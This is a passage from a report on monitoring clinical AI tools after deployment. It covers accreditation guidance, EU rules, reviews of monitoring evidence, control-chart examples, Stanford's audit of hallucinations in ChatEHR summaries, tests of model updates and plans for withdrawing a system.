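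Guidance for hospitals covers some of this gap. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance applies to administrative tools as well as clinical ones, and explicitly includes prior authorisation. Because it is addressed to healthcare organisations, it would cover a hospital's software for requesting approval but not an insurer's software for granting it.

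The guidance recommends more frequent checks for tools that influence clinical decisions. It also tells hospitals to agree with suppliers on who will do the monitoring, and to set up ways to learn about updates that might require an unplanned check. It does not specify an acceptable error rate or a minimum sample size.

The Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certification based on this guidance in June 2026 (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). The certification assesses a hospital's oversight, data management, monitoring and training. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that it does not certify individual AI products. A certified hospital could therefore still be using an inaccurate tool, although it should be more likely to discover the problem.

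The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to plan how they will monitor devices after release and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including medical devices that an outside body must assess. The Act also covers some decisions that device law may not, such as a public authority's use of AI to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Like the FDA, the EU allows some planned changes without a new assessment. The Act's duties on medical devices were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

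### Monitoring in practice

Published evidence on monitoring is thin. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 relevant sources up to November 2023. Only nine (23%) reported any testing or use of the methods in clinical care. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. One was an official guideline, which gave little advice on specific measures.

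A more recent review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It searched for peer-reviewed studies up to February 2026 and included 18, few of which monitored AI in live use. The evidence came mostly from high-income countries and leaned towards radiology. The reviewers classed the included studies of language models as pre-release tests. They did not search preprints or company reports, so hospitals may be doing more monitoring than the review suggests.

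Andersen and colleagues found that the most common approach was to track accuracy, which requires reference answers. A control chart can reveal a change in accuracy before any single result looks alarming. Suppose clinicians review 500 random decisions a week and normally find about five errors. They keep a running total, adding each week's errors and subtracting seven, but never letting it fall below zero. They investigate if the total exceeds eight.

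| Week | Errors found | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 11 | 10 |

The total triggers an investigation in week 6, but a rule requiring 12 errors in one week would not have triggered one. If the true rate doubled to ten errors a week, the total would rise by about three a week and usually pass the limit of eight within about a month. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

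It takes less work to monitor the system's inputs and outputs, such as patients' ages or the share of requests it approves. A sudden change can prompt a review even without reference answers. But Andersen and colleagues warn that such changes are a highly unpredictable guide to accuracy. In the blood thinner example, a fall in the share of patients with a recent kidney test would be worth investigating. It might mean a data connection had failed, or only that a new clinic had joined.

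A shift in case mix can also raise the overall error rate, as in the earlier example of routine and complex requests. El Arab and colleagues describe changes linked to patients' ages, admission routes, laboratory methods and scanner brands. To separate such a shift from a real decline in accuracy, analysts can calculate the error rate for each type of case and apply those rates to the original mix. In the example, the overall rate tripled, but the adjusted rate would stay at 0.2%. A programme should report both figures, because patients still experience three times as many errors.

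Successful treatment can also make an accurate warning look wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If doctors prevent 30 of those deteriorations, only 30% of the alerts will appear correct. Retraining the model on those outcomes could make it stop flagging patients like those it had helped. El Arab and colleagues cite a study in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful retraining. In another study, a model ran in shadow mode, which prevents the problem but also means patients don't benefit from the model.

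### Stanford's monitoring of ChatEHR

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of monitoring a language model system in live use. Stanford Medicine built the system, ChatEHR, to let clinicians ask questions about a patient's whole record. After a pilot, it made ChatEHR available to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. By the time of the paper, 1,075 people had completed the training and become routine users.

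Fixed benchmarks covered only part of what those users did. The team sorted the users' questions into 849 groups of tasks, and only ten of the 20 most common tasks matched ones in Stanford's set of medical benchmarks. Summarising was the most common task, so the team measured errors in the summaries directly.

An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each part of a summary with up to 200 passages retrieved from the patient's record. The team counted a claim as a hallucination if the passages did not support it, and as an inaccuracy if they contradicted it.

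| | Pilot, July 2025 | Live use, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Total unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with no more than one | 44% | 50% |

The live figures come from a 10% sample of conversations. Scaled up, they imply about 17,000 unsupported claims in under three months. A manual review of the pilot found common errors in the order of events, numerical values, and who had done what. The average does not reflect how severe these errors are.

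The judge's mistakes affect the figures in both directions. The judge could count a true statement as a hallucination if the search failed to retrieve the passage that supported it, and the judge may also have missed some real errors. The method cannot detect omissions, because it checks only what the summary contains. This is a serious gap when evaluating a tool that condenses several years of records, since a summary could leave out a drug allergy and still have no unsupported claims.

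User feedback would have given a more favourable picture. Only about 5% of users rated any answers, and 72.6% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. Yet half of all sampled summaries contained at least two unsupported claims. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines the wider question of when data a system generates in ordinary use can support claims about its quality.

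Stanford also runs seven automated tasks, such as identifying patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they gave feedback on. But feedback on flagged patients alone can't show how many suitable patients the system missed. Some tasks had no performance figure because Stanford launched them before it consistently collected feedback.

### Re-evaluation after updates

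Stanford creates a set of cases with reference answers for each new automated task, and reruns it when a supplier updates or retires the underlying model. It also periodically re-extracts some patients' data to check that the records reaching the model have not changed. Clinicians' later corrections go into the same sets. These additions keep the sets relevant but also change their difficulty, so comparing two model versions fairly requires scoring both on the same cases.

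The Canvas Medical experiments show how much a new model can matter. Clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, and the company used those criteria to compare seven versions of its scribe.

| Change tested | Median score | A quarter of notes scored below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| New output format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| New way of detecting instructions | 83.3% | 58.5% |
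| Latest models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The company's own engineering changes barely changed the median, but newer models raised it by 11 percentage points. An update that can affect results that much could also do harm, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer for a team's particular task. The last two changes were meant to save money, and the test gave some assurance that they had not noticeably lowered quality.

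An update can raise the average score while introducing new failures. Suppose it corrects 60 cases in a reference set and gets 15 wrong that the old version got right. The score improves by 45 cases, but clinicians should read those 15 before release, since any of them could reveal a new hazard.

Rerunning a test costs much less than building it, so cost is a poor reason to skip the test after an update. Canvas Medical spent about $3,600 on computing to test each version, whereas clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking the criteria.

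### Incident reports and withdrawal

An incident report can reveal a rare harm that sampling would probably miss. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend treating unsafe AI recommendations and major declines in performance after an update like other patient safety events. They also encourage hospitals to send confidential, de-identified reports to an independent organisation that can look for patterns across hospitals. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports might mean that care has become more dangerous or that staff have become better at reporting.

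Investigators need the exact input, output and system version. In the blood thinner example, they would also need the patient's kidney function at the time of renewal, because patients sometimes bleed even on the right dose. The team's estimate implies only 0.05 serious bleeds from unsafe doses per 10,000 requests, or about a 5% chance of seeing even one, so a single confirmed case would be a good reason to reopen the safety case.

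Withdrawal can happen in stages. The service could stop renewing one drug, return to an earlier version, or send every request to a clinician. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* similarly calls for hospitals to recalibrate the system or return to full clinician review if problems appear after launch.

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends planning how to remove a system safely if it begins to fail or its supplier goes out of business. If a changing system can't be monitored, the paper suggests a "sunset" clause, under which permission to use the system expires after a short time unless it passes a new evaluation. A removal plan has to include enough clinicians to take over the system's work. An insurer that has cut its reviewing staff because software approves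 most requests may be unable to switch the software off without delaying treatment.
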